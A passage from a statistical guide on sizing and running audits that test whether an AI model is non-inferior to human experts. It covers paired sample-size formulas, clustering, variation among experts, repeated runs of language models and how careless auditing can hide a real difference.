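In a paired audit, each document counts as +1 if only the model is right, −1 if only the expert is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The average of these values is d, the difference in accuracy. The average of their squares is the share of discordant documents, written ψ. The variance per document is therefore ψ − d², which leads to the paired standard error used earlier and to this sample size:

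n = ((z for α + z for β) / (δ + d))² × (ψ − d²)

This is the formula for non-inferiority, where d is negative if the model is worse. If the model and the experts are equally accurate, d is zero and the part after the z values reduces to ψ/δ².

The accuracy of the model and the experts limits ψ but does not determine it. If both are right 98% of the time and make their errors independently, exactly one of them is right on 2 × 0.98 × 0.02 = 3.92% of documents. Zhong's formula contains the same term, 2p(1 − p), so the paired formula also gives 1,506. The registry's number therefore suits a paired audit if the model's errors are independent of the registrars' errors.

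The audit can be smaller if the same confusing reports mislead both the model and the expert. Suppose they share half their errors, so that both are wrong on 1% of documents, only the model is wrong on another 1%, and only the expert is wrong on another 1%. The discordant share is then 2%, and the required sample falls to 769. The statistician Robert Connor noted in 1987 that a two-group formula often gives a safe approximation for matched pairs. Here it gives about twice the sample needed.

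Pairing greatly reduces the number of documents needed when the two sides are alike. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) calculated how many questions would be needed to detect the difference within each of 40 pairs of language models on a public leaderboard. The paired formula needed fewer questions than the unpaired one in every case, by a median factor of 2.15. In Singh's 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals, the overall reduction was a factor of 4.2. However, a compressed model inherits most of its original's mistakes, and a model may not share as many with a tumour registrar.

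Hard questions do not necessarily require a larger sample. In Singh's table, GPQA, the set of difficult science questions, needs 749 questions, about a third as many as MMLU, because compressed models and their originals disagree on fewer of its questions.

Planners who have only a two-group calculator can multiply its result by (1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two sides' right and wrong answers. They must check that the calculator's formula includes the 2 at the front, which accounts for the chance error on both sides. In Kotawala's example, with accuracies of 65% and 60%, leaving out the 2 gives 515 questions instead of 1,028.

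### Planning for the test that auditors will use

The formulas so far assume the simple confidence interval, which is unreliable when discordant documents are rare. Nam (1997), in *Establishing equivalence of 2 treatments and sample-size requirements in matched-pairs design*, found that an older paired equivalence test of this simple type gives false positives more often than it should. Auditors who follow the earlier advice and use Tango's score test need a somewhat larger sample than these formulas give.

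Tango's test computes the standard error as if the model were exactly δ worse, so the two z values have to multiply different amounts of variation:

n = ((z for α × √(2q − δ(1 + δ)) + z for β × √(ψ − d²)) / (δ + d))²

To find q, planners use the quadratic equation given earlier, with expected shares of documents in place of the counts. For the registry's inputs, the results are:

| Errors of the model and the expert | Discordant share | Simple interval | Tango's test |
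|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3.92% | 1,506 | 1,651 |
| Half shared | 2.00% | 769 | 982 |

The gap widens as discordant documents become rarer. If half the errors were shared, an audit of 769 reports would contain only about 15 discordant ones, and Tango's test would have a power of about 93%, not 97.5%.

*Is a Single Nephrographic Phase Computed Tomography Sufficient for Detecting Urothelial Carcinoma* compared a one-phase CT scan with the usual four-phase scan in the same patients to test whether the shorter scan was non-inferior at finding urinary tract cancers. The planners set a margin of 7.5 points, expected 5–10% of pairs to be discordant and wanted 80% power. Using a method related to Tango's, they calculated that they needed 200 to 229 patients, and they aimed for 300 to allow for dropouts. With the same inputs, the simple formula gives 70 to 140 patients, and the formula for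 Tango's test gives about 115 to 170. A protocol should therefore name the formula or software used to calculate its sample size, as well as the inputs.

### Estimating the discordant share

Nobody knows ψ before the audit. *Sample size re-estimation in paired comparative diagnostic accuracy studies* (McCray, Titman and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial in which doctors added a PET/CT scan to the usual tests for pancreatic cancer, hoping to raise the share of cancers found from 81% to 90%. The trial needed 598 participants if the cancers found by the old and new procedures overlapped as little as possible, and 186 if they overlapped as much as possible.

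The range is just as wide in an audit like the registry's, but the upper end is easier to plan for. If two readers are each wrong on 2% of documents, ψ is 3.92% when their errors are independent and at most 4%, when they never make the same mistake. The required sample rises only from 1,506 to 1,537 documents. Planners with highly accurate experts can therefore assume independent errors, and the main risk is reading more documents than necessary. If the readers are each right only 80% of the time, however, ψ is 32% for independent errors but could be as high as 40%.

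A wrong guess about accuracy is more dangerous. If the registrars and the model are each right 96% of the time instead of 98%, and their errors are independent, ψ is 7.68%. The registry then needs 2,951 reports to keep its planned power, almost twice as many as at 98%.

Some teams estimate ψ from a pilot. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models*, a comparison of four models on diagnoses in an emergency intensive care unit, used a pilot of 30 cases. A specialised model and the best general one, GPT-5.1, were discordant on 11 (36.7%). A pilot this small is compatible with a true share of about 22% to 54%, and the required sample size is proportional to that share.

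The sample size calculation in that pilot used too large a gap. The specialised model alone was right on seven of the 30 cases and the general model alone on four, a gap of three cases, or 10 points. But the team entered 18 points, the difference between reported accuracies of 72% and 54%, and got a minimum of 156 cases. (Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of cases out of 30.) Detecting a 10-point gap with the same discordant share takes about three and a half times as many cases as detecting an 18-point gap.

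Auditors can also correct the estimate partway through. Stark, Hesse and colleagues (2022), in *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, recalculate the sample size from the share of cases on which the two tests have disagreed so far, without looking at which test is doing better. In their simulations, this did not raise the rate of false positives. The method especially suits tasks with two labels, because auditors can count the disagreements before an adjudicator decides who was right.

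However, the count takes time to become useful. After three of the registry's monthly batches, or about 378 reports, the auditors would expect 15 disagreements if errors were independent and eight if half were shared, so a count of about 11 would fit either case. Recalculating after six months would be safer, and the protocol should set the date and rule for doing so in advance.

### If the model is slightly worse

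All the sample sizes for the registry so far assume that the model is exactly as accurate as the experts. A non-inferiority claim allows a small loss of accuracy, so planners should also check what happens if the model is slightly less accurate. The next table keeps the experts' accuracy at 98%, the margin at 2 points and the errors independent, and uses the simple interval.

| True difference, in points | Chance of showing non-inferiority with 1,506 reports | Chance of showing equivalence with 1,506 reports | Reports needed for 90% power, non-inferiority |
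|---|---|---|---|
| +1.0 | over 99.9% | 62% | 345 |
| +0.5 | 99.9% | 88% | 578 |
| 0 | 97.5% | 95% | 1,030 |
| −0.5 | 79% | 79% | 2,054 |
| −1.0 | 42% | 42% | 5,118 |
| −1.5 | 13% | 13% | about 22,400 |

A model that is 1 point worse, a loss the registry had declared acceptable, has only a 42% chance of passing the audit. Raising that chance to 90% would require about 5,100 reports, five times as many as for an equally accurate model. Halving the distance between the true difference and the limit, from 2 points to 1, quadruples the sample. The rest of the increase comes from the model's additional errors, which raise the discordant share from 3.92% to 4.88%.

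Here too, the test needs fewer reports when the model and the expert make some of the same errors. If the model is wrong on 3% of reports, the expert on 2%, and both on 1%, about 3,140 reports are enough.

Flight and Julious illustrate the effect with a trial of a painkiller for rheumatoid arthritis. The margin is 2.5 mm on a pain scale, and the planners want 90% power. If the drugs are equally good, a non-inferiority trial needs 338 patients per group. It needs 527 if the new drug is half a millimetre worse, and 235 if it is half a millimetre better. An equivalence trial needs 417 for equal drugs and 530 for a half-millimetre difference in either direction, so a better drug does not reduce the number of patients needed. Similarly, in the table, a model that is 1 point better has only a 62% chance of passing the registry's two-sided test.

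Singh describes the figures in the compression tables as lower bounds because the number of documents required grows without limit as the true difference approaches the margin. Assuming no difference is the most favourable case for an equivalence test. If the registry had thought its model equally likely to be as good as the registrars or 1 point worse, its chance of showing non-inferiority would have been about 70%, rather than the 97.5% it planned for.

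A sensible value for the calculation is the lowest accuracy at which managers would still be glad to use the model. If they would be glad to use a model that is half a point worse, the audit needs 2,054 reports to give that model a 90% chance of passing. If they would be glad to use one that is 1.5 points worse, an audit with a 2-point margin would need too many reports to be practical, and they should decide whether they really object to a loss of 2 points before the audit starts.

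### Enough documents of each kind

The registry planned its sample for overall accuracy but gave separate accuracy figures for reportable and non-reportable reports. If 65% of reports are reportable, as in its retraining data, a sample of 1,506 contains about 979 reportable and 527 non-reportable reports.

The 979 reports are nearly enough for a 2-point margin. If both sides are 98% accurate on them and make independent errors, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 1.2 points either way, and the power to show non-inferiority is 88%. The 527 non-reportable reports are far too few. The retrained models were right on 92% of non-reportable reports in testing. If the registrars do equally well and errors are again independent, the interval extends about 3.3 points either way. This is more than the margin, so the audit could not show non-inferiority on these reports even if both sides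 scored the same. If half the errors were shared, the interval would still extend 2.4 points either way.

To make a separate claim about each kind of document, planners calculate how many documents of that kind they need, then divide by that kind's share of all documents to get the total sample size. The results below assume equal accuracy, independent errors and 90% power for non-inferiority.

| Kind of report | Accuracy | Margin | Reports of this kind | Flagged reports to sample |
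|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable | 98% | 2 points | 1,030 | 1,585 |
| Reportable | 98% | 1 point | 4,119 | 6,337 |
| Reportable | 98% | 0.5 points | 16,476 | 25,348 |
| Non-reportable | 92% | 2 points | 3,867 | 11,049 |
| Non-reportable | 92% | 10 points | 155 | 443 |

Margins of 10 points on non-reportable reports and half a point on reportable ones seemed reasonable when measured in hours of work and missed tumours. The 10-point margin takes little work to test, but the half-point margin takes more than 25,000 reports, or about 420 hours of reading, close to half of the 900 hours that the models save. At the registry's pace of 126 reports a month, the audit would last almost 17 years. Shared errors could halve the number of reports, but that would still be far too many.

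A registry in this position cannot solve the problem statistically. It can pay for a larger audit, or it can test the tightest margin its budget allows and state that a half-point loss remains possible. An audit with a 1-point margin needs about 6,300 reports and 106 hours. The registry should not describe the margin it can afford as the clinically acceptable one.

Requiring success on both kinds of report also lowers the power. No report belongs to both groups, so the two results are independent and their probabilities multiply. If each comparison has 90% power, an equally accurate model has an 81% chance of passing both. Raising that chance to 90% requires about 95% power in each comparison, which takes roughly 23% more documents.

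Stark and colleagues avoid some of the waste by letting the two comparisons have different power. In the pancreatic cancer trial, the usual method required 74 patients with cancer and 47 without. Because 47% of the patients were expected to have cancer, the trial would have to recruit 157 patients to get enough with cancer, but only 88 to get enough without. Recruiting 157 gives the comparison of patients without cancer more power than planned. Stark and colleagues instead choose the two powers so that both comparisons need the same total and the product of the two powers still reaches the target. This reduces the total most when one kind of case is much rarer than the other.

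### If the experts' answers are the key

An audit that uses the experts' answers as the key needs a different formula, because the only thing left to estimate is r, the true rate at which the model disagrees with them:

n = ((z for α × √(δ(1 − δ)) + z for β × √(r(1 − r))) / (δ − r))²

To rule out a disagreement rate of 2% with 90% power when the true rate is 1%, auditors need about 1,600 documents, and they would pass the model if it disagreed with the experts on 21 or fewer. With a true rate of 0.5% they need about 590 documents, and with 1.5% about 7,400. If the true rate is 2% or more, no sample is large enough.

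The limit on disagreement has to allow for the experts' own errors, because two 98%-accurate registrars who err independently already disagree on 3.9% of reports. A model that is 96% accurate, the lowest the registry would accept, disagrees with such a registrar on 5.8% of reports. Ruling out a disagreement rate of 5.8% when the true rate is 3.9% takes about 1,360 documents. The 5.8% limit is right only if the registrars are 98% accurate and the errors are independent, and auditors can't check either assumption without adjudicators.

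A related design compares the model's accuracy with a fixed benchmark, such as the 98% that the registry assumed for its registrars. The Chinese University of Hong Kong's *Sample Size Calculator* has a version for this design, which takes a "known success proportion" as an input. Only the model's accuracy now has sampling error, so the registry's 1,506 falls by half, to 753. The smaller number is valid only if the benchmark is known exactly. If the benchmark came from an earlier check of 500 reports, it would be uncertain by about 1.2 points either way, more than half the margin, and the formula would not account for that. Someone other than the registrars would also have to supply the correct answers for the model's 753 reports, because the registrars' accuracy is the benchmark.

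### Do equivalence trials need fewer subjects?

The formulas do not support Gondara and colleagues' expectation that an equivalence design needs a smaller sample, which they call "arguably the most important property for a model audit".

With two equal groups, a two-sided 5% test and 90% power, a superiority trial that looks for a difference of δ needs about 21σ²/δ² patients per group, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. A non-inferiority trial with margin δ, tested at 2.5%, needs the same number if the treatments are equally good. Flight and Julious give 26σ²/δ² for an equivalence trial, which is about 24% more because the trial can fail at either margin.

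In practice the gap is much larger, because the δ in a non-inferiority or equivalence trial is usually smaller. A superiority trial is designed to detect an effect large enough to justify a new drug, while a non-inferiority margin is only part of such an effect (4 points out of 10 in the European Medicines Agency's example). If the outcome is equally variable in both trials, a trial with a 4-point margin needs (10/4)² = 6.25 times as many patients as one designed to detect a 10-point advantage over placebo. The R documentation page *size.equiv.prop.ps*, which describes a function for calculating sample sizes for paired equivalence tests, warns that such tests often need very large samples.

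The registry's reasoning is still partly right, because showing that a good model is non-inferior takes far fewer reports than showing that it is superior. If the model is exactly as good as the experts, a superiority audit of any size can't be expected to succeed, while a non-inferiority audit with 1,030 reports has 90% power. If the model is 1 point better than experts who are right 98% of the time, showing superiority takes about 3,100 reports and showing non-inferiority takes 345.

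But this advantage applies only to non-inferiority tests. A model that is 1 point better is as far from the upper limit of +2 as it is from zero, so showing equivalence also takes about 3,100 reports. Dropping the upper test would have saved the registry's registrars time.

### Working out the number

A planner can do the whole calculation with a pocket calculator or a spreadsheet:

1. Write down the claim, the margin and the level of each one-sided test. At 2.5%, the z for α is 1.96.
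2. Choose the power. For 90%, the second z is 1.28 for non-inferiority. For equivalence with no true difference it is 1.64, from β/2. If the planner expects a difference, an equivalence audit has no exact formula, and a computer has to try different sample sizes until the power is high enough.
3. Set the experts' expected accuracy, and the lowest accuracy at which the organisation would still want the model to pass. The gap between them is d.
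4. Start with the discordant share for independent errors, which is the experts' accuracy times the model's error rate, plus the model's accuracy times the experts' error rate. Use a lower share only if a reasonably large pilot supports it.
5. Apply the paired formula, in the version for the test that the auditors will use. If the claim covers several kinds of document, do this for each kind, divide by its share of the whole and take the largest total.
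6. Divide the result by the proportion of documents that will yield a usable comparison. The intensive care study added 10% to its 156 cases and planned for 172, but losing a tenth of 172 leaves only 155. Dividing by 0.9 gives 174.
7. Repeat the calculation with a less accurate expert and a slightly worse model, and record both results in the protocol beside the number chosen.
8. Convert the number into hours of expert time, including adjudication. If there are too few hours, reduce the power or the ambition of the claim openly, and leave the margin alone.

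These formulas assume that each document is independent evidence. That assumption would fail if several reports came from one patient, or if a few readers, each with their own habits, rated the documents.

### When to simulate

The formulas also rely on a normal approximation, which is inaccurate for small counts. Simulation is a better way to plan an audit when the auditors expect fewer than about 30 discordant documents. It is also better if the model has to pass several tests at once, if the adjudicators will make mistakes, or if the auditors oversample a rare kind of document and then weight the results.

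A simulation of a paired audit needs only the probabilities that both the model and the expert are right, only the model is right, only the expert is right, and both are wrong. If each is right on 98% of documents and they share half their errors, these probabilities are 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%. The simulation uses them to randomly assign each document one of the four outcomes, then applies the planned test and records whether the model passed. The power is the share of passes over 10,000 repetitions. Kotawala ran a similar check for ordinary tests of a difference, resampling the real answers of three pairs of models 1,000 times each. At the sample sizes that the paired formula prescribed for 80% power, the tests detected the difference in 80% of the resamples, give or take 3 points.

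The planner should then run the simulation again with a model that is exactly δ worse than the experts. For the registry, that could mean 95.5% both right, 0.5% only the model right, 2.5% only the expert right, and 1.5% both wrong. The model should pass in about 2.5% of these simulated audits. With 10,000 repetitions, the simulated rate is accurate to about 0.3 percentage points, so a rate of 4% would show that the test is too lenient at the planned sample size.

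To add adjudication errors, the computer can swap the winner on, say, 30% of the discordant documents before it applies the test. A model that is 2 points worse will then pass far more often than 2.5% of the time. A larger sample makes this worse, because the interval narrows around a difference that is too small.

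## Variation among experts, sites and repeated model outputs

The sample size formulas assume that documents are independent. But ten reports by one pathologist share a vocabulary, a layout and perhaps a habit of putting the diagnosis last. A model that misreads one of them is more likely to misread the others, so the tenth report adds less information than a report by a new pathologist would. If auditors treat all ten as independent, their confidence interval will be too narrow. The interval can also be too narrow when only a few experts take part, or when auditors run the model several times on each document.

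### Reports that resemble one another

Statisticians call a group of related documents a cluster. The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the required sample:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of documents in each cluster, and ρ is now the correlation between two documents from the same cluster. With 10 reports per pathologist and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.45, so the registry needs about 2,184 reports instead of 1,506. With only 1,506, it would have as much information as 1,039 independent reports, and its power would fall from 97.5% to about 90%. If the auditors also ignored the clusters in their analysis, they would accept a model that is exactly 2 points worse in about 5.2% of audits instead of 2.5%.

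Even a tiny correlation matters when the clusters are large, as they are when a few laboratories supply all the reports:

| Reports per cluster | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,521 | 1,581 | 1,807 |
| 10 | 1,642 | 2,184 | 4,217 |
| 100 | 2,997 | 8,961 | 31,325 |

A paired audit has to account for correlation among the per-document differences between the model and the expert (+1, 0 or −1), rather than correlation among their accuracies. If a pathologist's reports confuse both the model and the expert, their errors largely cancel in the difference. A writing habit that misleads only one of them is a problem because those errors don't cancel.

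The design effect also depends on how the auditors choose the documents. The registry drew its reports at random from everything eMaRC had flagged. For a claim about that stream of reports, each draw is independent, however much the pathologists differ. The registry would need the larger sample if it first picked some pathologists and then took ten reports from each, or if the claim covered pathologists outside the stream, such as next year's recruits or those in another province.

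Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, give a non-inferiority test for clustered data that does not require an estimate of ρ. The test adds up the results within each cluster and measures how much the totals vary. For a difference in accuracy, its standard error comes to:

standard error = √(sum over clusters of (bᵢ − cᵢ − mᵢd)²) / n

For cluster i, bᵢ is the number of documents that only the model got right, cᵢ is the number that only the expert got right, and mᵢ is the total number of documents. d is the observed difference. If every cluster contains one document, this is the paired formula used earlier.

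In the worked audit, 20 reports were right only for the expert and 15 only for the model. Suppose one pathologist wrote ten of the sampled reports, including eight of those 20, and every other discordant report came from a different person. When the variance calculation groups reports by pathologist, those eight model errors contribute 8² = 64 instead of 8. The standard error rises from 0.39 to 0.63 points and the interval widens to −1.57 to +0.91, which is still within the 2-point margin.

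Hong and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 50 to 200 clusters of 100 to 300 observations each. When all the observations in a cluster had a correlation of 0.8 with each other, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 18% to 45% of the time, while the clustered intervals contained it 91% to 95% of the time. Pathology reports are likely to be far less correlated, so the ordinary method would not normally fail this badly in an audit.

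The paper's example with real data uses smartphone motion measurements from 30 people who were walking, sitting or doing one of four other activities. A small classification model was tested on 25 of these people and scored 0.774 on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. The required score was 0.755. If every measurement is treated as independent, the model scores significantly above the requirement (p < 0.001). If the measurements are clustered by person, the standard error is about five times as large and the result is not significant (p = 0.181). Each person supplied roughly 370 measurements, so a correlation of about 0.06 between measurements from the same person would be enough to explain the larger standard error.

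To plan a sample, auditors can replace ψ − d² in the paired formula with the clustered variance from a pilot, but the pilot needs enough clusters. In the smartphone example, the small model was 1.5 points behind a larger one in a pilot with three people, but 7.2 points behind in the final test. Hong and colleagues also warn that the test itself becomes unreliable with few clusters.

Sites are usually the largest clusters and the fewest in number. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI system with the second human reader on mammograms from 45,602 women at two London screening centres. Pairs drawn from 22 readers settled the cases that needed arbitration. The share of cancers caught was 1.2 points higher with the AI system (interval −0.7 to +3.2), which easily met the 5-point non-inferiority margin.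 The paper's superiority tests allowed for clustering, but its non-inferiority test was an ordinary paired test that did not. This hardly matters here, because the interval would have reached the margin only with a design effect above about 10.

Two centres are still too few to predict what would happen at a third. The AI system raised the number of arbitrations by 142% at the centre that sent only disagreements to arbitration, and by 22% at the centre that sent every proposed recall. An organisation that will use a model only at its own sites can sample documents from every one, but a claim about hospitals in general needs many more sites.

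### A few experts standing in for all experts

The conclusion that a model is no worse than "clinical experts" usually refers to more experts than the three or four who took part in the audit. Those few are a sample of experts, so variation among experts adds uncertainty that reading more documents does not reduce. If experts' true accuracy averages 98%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point between experts, then using three experts contributes 1/√3, or about 0.6 points, to the standard error.

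A simple way to allow for variation among experts is to give each expert a separate random batch of documents, compute the difference between the model and the expert in each batch, and apply a t test to the differences. With only three experts, the estimate of how much experts vary is poor, so the test statistic has to exceed 4.30 instead of 1.96. The table below shows the approximate chance that a 98%-accurate model passes this test at a 2-point margin, if it makes its errors independently of the experts.

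| Experts | Their contribution to the standard error | Chance of passing, 1,506 documents in all | Chance of passing, unlimited documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 points | 32% | 47% |
| 5 | 0.45 points | 60% | 91% |
| 10 | 0.32 points | 84% | over 99% |
| 20 | 0.22 points | 93% | over 99% |

With three experts, no number of documents gives an equally accurate model even an even chance of passing.

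Radiologists have long had the same problem when they compare two kinds of scan. According to *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, a typical study has 4 to 10 radiologists, with 25 to 100 cases with the disease and 25 to 100 without it. Multi-reader multi-case analysis divides the chance error into parts due to the readers, the cases and the combination of the two. *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis* (Gallas, 2022) explains that the results then apply to the wider populations of readers and cases.

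*Hypothesis testing in noninferiority and equivalence MRMC ROC studies* (Chen, Petrick and Sahiner, 2012) adapts this analysis to non-inferiority. The test has the same form as the lower test of TOST, but its standard error includes variation among both readers and cases.

Chen, Petrick and Sahiner give an example that compares two types of MRI scan for a torn aorta. They measure performance by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a reader rates a random patient with the disease as more suspicious than one without it. They assumed the new scan was 0.04 better and set a margin of 0.01. If the difference between the scans varies from reader to reader by about 0.01, three readers need 1,898 cases for 80% power, four need 491 and five need 330. Adding a fourth reader cuts the total number of readings by almost two thirds.

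Differences in skill among experts make an audit of a language model harder than the radiology study. In that study, the same people read both kinds of scan, so a reader's general skill cancels out of the comparison. In an audit, the model takes the expert's place, so all of the variation in skill among experts affects the result.

### Separate batches or shared ones

In a fully crossed study, every expert reads every document, whereas in a split-plot study each expert or group of experts reads a different batch. In *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues at the FDA (2026) used a split-plot design to test whether a neural network performed like human readers. The task was to say which of two brain images contained a pair of dots rather than a line. They set a margin of 10 points in either direction.

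In a pilot, three readers judged the same 50 image pairs and got 93.3% right, while the network got 88% on a separate set. The 5.3-point gap left 4.7 points of the margin for chance error. The team calculated the standard error for various numbers of readers and image pairs, and chose four readers with 160 separate pairs each.

The pilot data also show the advantage of giving each reader a separate batch of image pairs. Some pairs are hard for everyone, so a second reading of the same pair adds less information than a reading of a new one. Based on the pilot's variance figures, the standard error of the readers' average is 1.1 points when four readers judge 640 separate pairs between them. It would have been 1.7 points if all four had judged the same 160 pairs, which also takes 640 readings.

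The network passed under all four imaging conditions, but only narrowly in two, where the upper end of the interval was 9.5 points better than the readers. The wider of those two intervals ran from 0.8 points worse to 9.5 points better, or about 5.2 points either side of its midpoint, compared with about 3.9 in the plan. A pilot with three readers is too small to give a reliable estimate of how much readers vary.

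For most audits, giving each expert a separate batch of documents is the better use of expert time. But no two experts then read the same document, so the auditors cannot measure inter-annotator agreement unless they add a small batch that all the experts read.

### These experts, the average expert or the best expert

The protocol should name the experts to whom the claim applies, because the choice changes both the design and the analysis.

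The easiest claim to support is that a model is no worse than a specific group of experts. If a registry has ten registrars, all ten can take part, each reading a share of the sample proportional to their normal workload. Because the claim covers only those ten people, variation among them adds no uncertainty, and formulas that account only for the sampling of documents are enough. This claim suits an organisation that is replacing the work of its own staff, at least until the staff change. Tests that replace one annotator at a time also measure chance error over documents but not over people, so they support only this kind of claim.

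A claim that a model is no worse than the average expert extends to experts who did not take part in the audit. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* accordingly defines non-inferiority by the expected performance of readers. The audit needs a multi-reader analysis and, if experts vary as much as in the table above, at least five to ten experts. If possible, they should be selected at random from a staff list, since volunteers may be unusually good or unusually interested in AI.

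Showing that a model is no worse than the best expert requires many more documents than showing it is no worse than the average one. If experts' accuracy has a mean of 98% and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the best of five experts will typically be about 99.2% accurate. A model that matches the average expert is then 1.2 points behind the best one. Showing with 90% power that this model is within 2 points of the best expert takes about 4,500 documents, compared with 1,030 for an expert whose accuracy equals the model's.

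Auditors also cannot simply compare the model with the highest expert score. If five equally good experts each read 300 reports, the top score will be about 0.9 points too high by chance. It is fairer to name the best expert beforehand, from earlier records, or to require the model to pass against every participant. The second option needs no stricter significance level, for the same reason that TOST doesn't, but each comparison needs its own full sample. Under either option, a pass covers only the experts who took part.

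### When the model changes its answer

The registry's BERT models give the same answer each time they process the same report. Conversational models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* uses "repeatability" for the agreement between outputs under identical conditions.

A language model can often give different answers when it repeats the same task. In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, GPT-5-mini rated the risk of bias in published studies five times, and only 62% of the 1,019 assessments got the same rating every time. Individual outputs can change even when the overall score is stable. In *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, three runs had similar overall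 scores, but any two runs differed on 3.4% to 4.9% of the 408 labels.

Auditors can score one run per document, the average of several runs, or the majority vote of several runs. The first two estimate the same accuracy, but the average is less noisy. A majority vote is in effect a different system. Suppose a model is always right on 90% of documents and right 70% of the time on the rest. Its accuracy is 97% when scored on one run or an average, but 98.4% when scored on a majority vote of five runs. If the model is right only 30% of the time on the difficult documents, voting lowers its accuracy from 93% to 91.6%.

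The audit should score the answer that people will use. If the deployed system runs once per document, the auditors can score one run or average the scores of several. If it takes a vote of five runs, they should treat each vote as a single answer. The audit should also use the deployed system's temperature setting, which controls how random the answers are. Wang (2025) notes in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that lowering the temperature changes a model's average score as well as its noise.

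Chen, Maddali and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, asked 12 models ten yes/no questions about each of 100 lung patients' notes, running each question ten times. They reported accuracy as the average over the runs, but used the majority vote for the significance tests against three clinicians. They described seven models as reaching human-level accuracy, meaning that the tests found no significant difference. A hospital that would run the model once per question would be using a different system from the one tested. The statistical methods also don't account for the clustering of ten questions within each note.

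Running a model repeatedly on the same documents is no substitute for testing it on more documents. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. About 80% of the problems had the same result in all five runs, and the correlation between runs on the same problem was 0.744 for the median model. The design effect for five runs is therefore 1 + 4 × 0.744, or about 4. Treating the 495 runs as independent gives an interval about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems. Compared with a single run, unlimited runs would narrow the correct interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most.

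Wang finds a larger benefit from averaging repeated runs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, averaging cuts the smallest significant difference between two typical models from 8 points to between 2 and 4. But Wang compares models that tend to find the same questions hard, so pairing removes most of the other variation and run-to-run noise is a large part of what remains. An expert probably shares fewer of a model's mistakes than another model does. Experts also can't give fresh answers to the same questions, because they remember their earlier ones. If the registry's model were conversational, with a correlation of 0.744 between runs, and its errors were independent of the registrars', unlimited runs would narrow the audit's interval by about 7%, as would about 220 extra reports.

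Two or three runs per document are still worthwhile, since they cost little compared with paying an expert. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs are enough to estimate how much of the variation comes from the model. The auditors should average the runs for each document before the analysis, so that each document counts once, and report how often the answer changed between runs.

Results also vary with the wording of the prompt, and *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) separates this variation from run-to-run noise. If the organisation has fixed the prompt, it is part of the system under test and the audit needs only that prompt. If clinicians will type their own questions, the audit also needs a sample of their prompts, and a small sample limits the conclusion just as having few experts does.

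## Running the audit and repeating it after the model changes

Careless work reduces an audit's assay sensitivity, which is its ability to detect a real difference, even when the audit has enough documents and experts. Hurried experts, vague labels and adjudicators who guess all reduce it, usually by making the model and the experts look more alike than they are.

Sloppy work can shrink the measured difference between groups. In a superiority trial, this does not raise the risk of a false success, because a smaller difference is harder to distinguish from zero. In an equivalence or non-inferiority trial, however, a small difference counts as success. The FDA guidance warns that sloppy work can therefore produce a false finding of non-inferiority, and that researchers usually can't correct for its effects afterwards.

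Since 1985, US rules have required drug companies to explain why similar results for two drugs mean that both worked rather than that neither did. When a model and a group of experts get similar scores, auditors likewise have to ask whether both did well or neither did.

### How careless work hides a difference

The British Columbia registry gave its registrars one minute per report, which is a fast reader's pace. Suppose registrars are right 98% of the time at their normal speed but only 96% of the time when hurried, and outside adjudicators decide the correct answers. A model that is right 95% of the time is 3 points behind the unhurried registrars and should fail at a 2-point margin. With 1,506 reports and independent errors, it would pass against them less than once in a thousand audits. Against the hurried registrars it would pass about once in four. The time limit in an audit should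 therefore match the experts' ordinary work. (In the registry's own audit, hurry would have hurt the model, because the registrars' answers were also the key.)

Including too many easy documents has a similar effect. Suppose a fifth of all reports are hard, the experts get 90% of those right and the model 75%, and the two are equally accurate on the rest. The true gap is 3 points. If only a tenth of the audited reports are hard, the measured gap shrinks to 1.5 points and falls inside the margin. The European Medicines Agency lets equivalence trials recruit patients in whom a difference would show up more clearly, but only if the selection does not change the difference. Document difficulty does change the gap between a model and an expert, so auditors who deliberately oversample hard documents must weight the results back to the real mix.

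If the labels are vague, adjudicators have to guess, and their random mistakes shrink the measured difference. With two possible labels, the effect is:

measured difference = (1 − 2e) × true difference

Here e is the share of disagreements that the adjudicators settle wrongly. This is why a 30% error rate shrank a 2-point gap to 0.8 points in the earlier example.

Coarse scales can hide a difference even when every rating is accurate. Suppose experts' summaries get five out of five in 70% of cases and four in 28%, while the model's get five in 30% and four in 68%. The remaining 2% of each get three. The averages differ by 0.4 points, but if the auditors count four or more as "acceptable", both the experts and the model score 98%. The European draft advises against cutting a continuous measure into success and failure for this reason. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language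 Models* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 health care studies in which people rated models' answers, and found that five-point scales were common and most panels had five members or fewer.

A language model used as a judge can lose its sensitivity without any visible fault. Zhang and Yang found that after a small update from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, the judge gave 93% of research proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and its output had no formatting errors. If auditors used such a judge to compare a model with experts, the two would nearly always tie.

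### Checking that the audit could have found a difference

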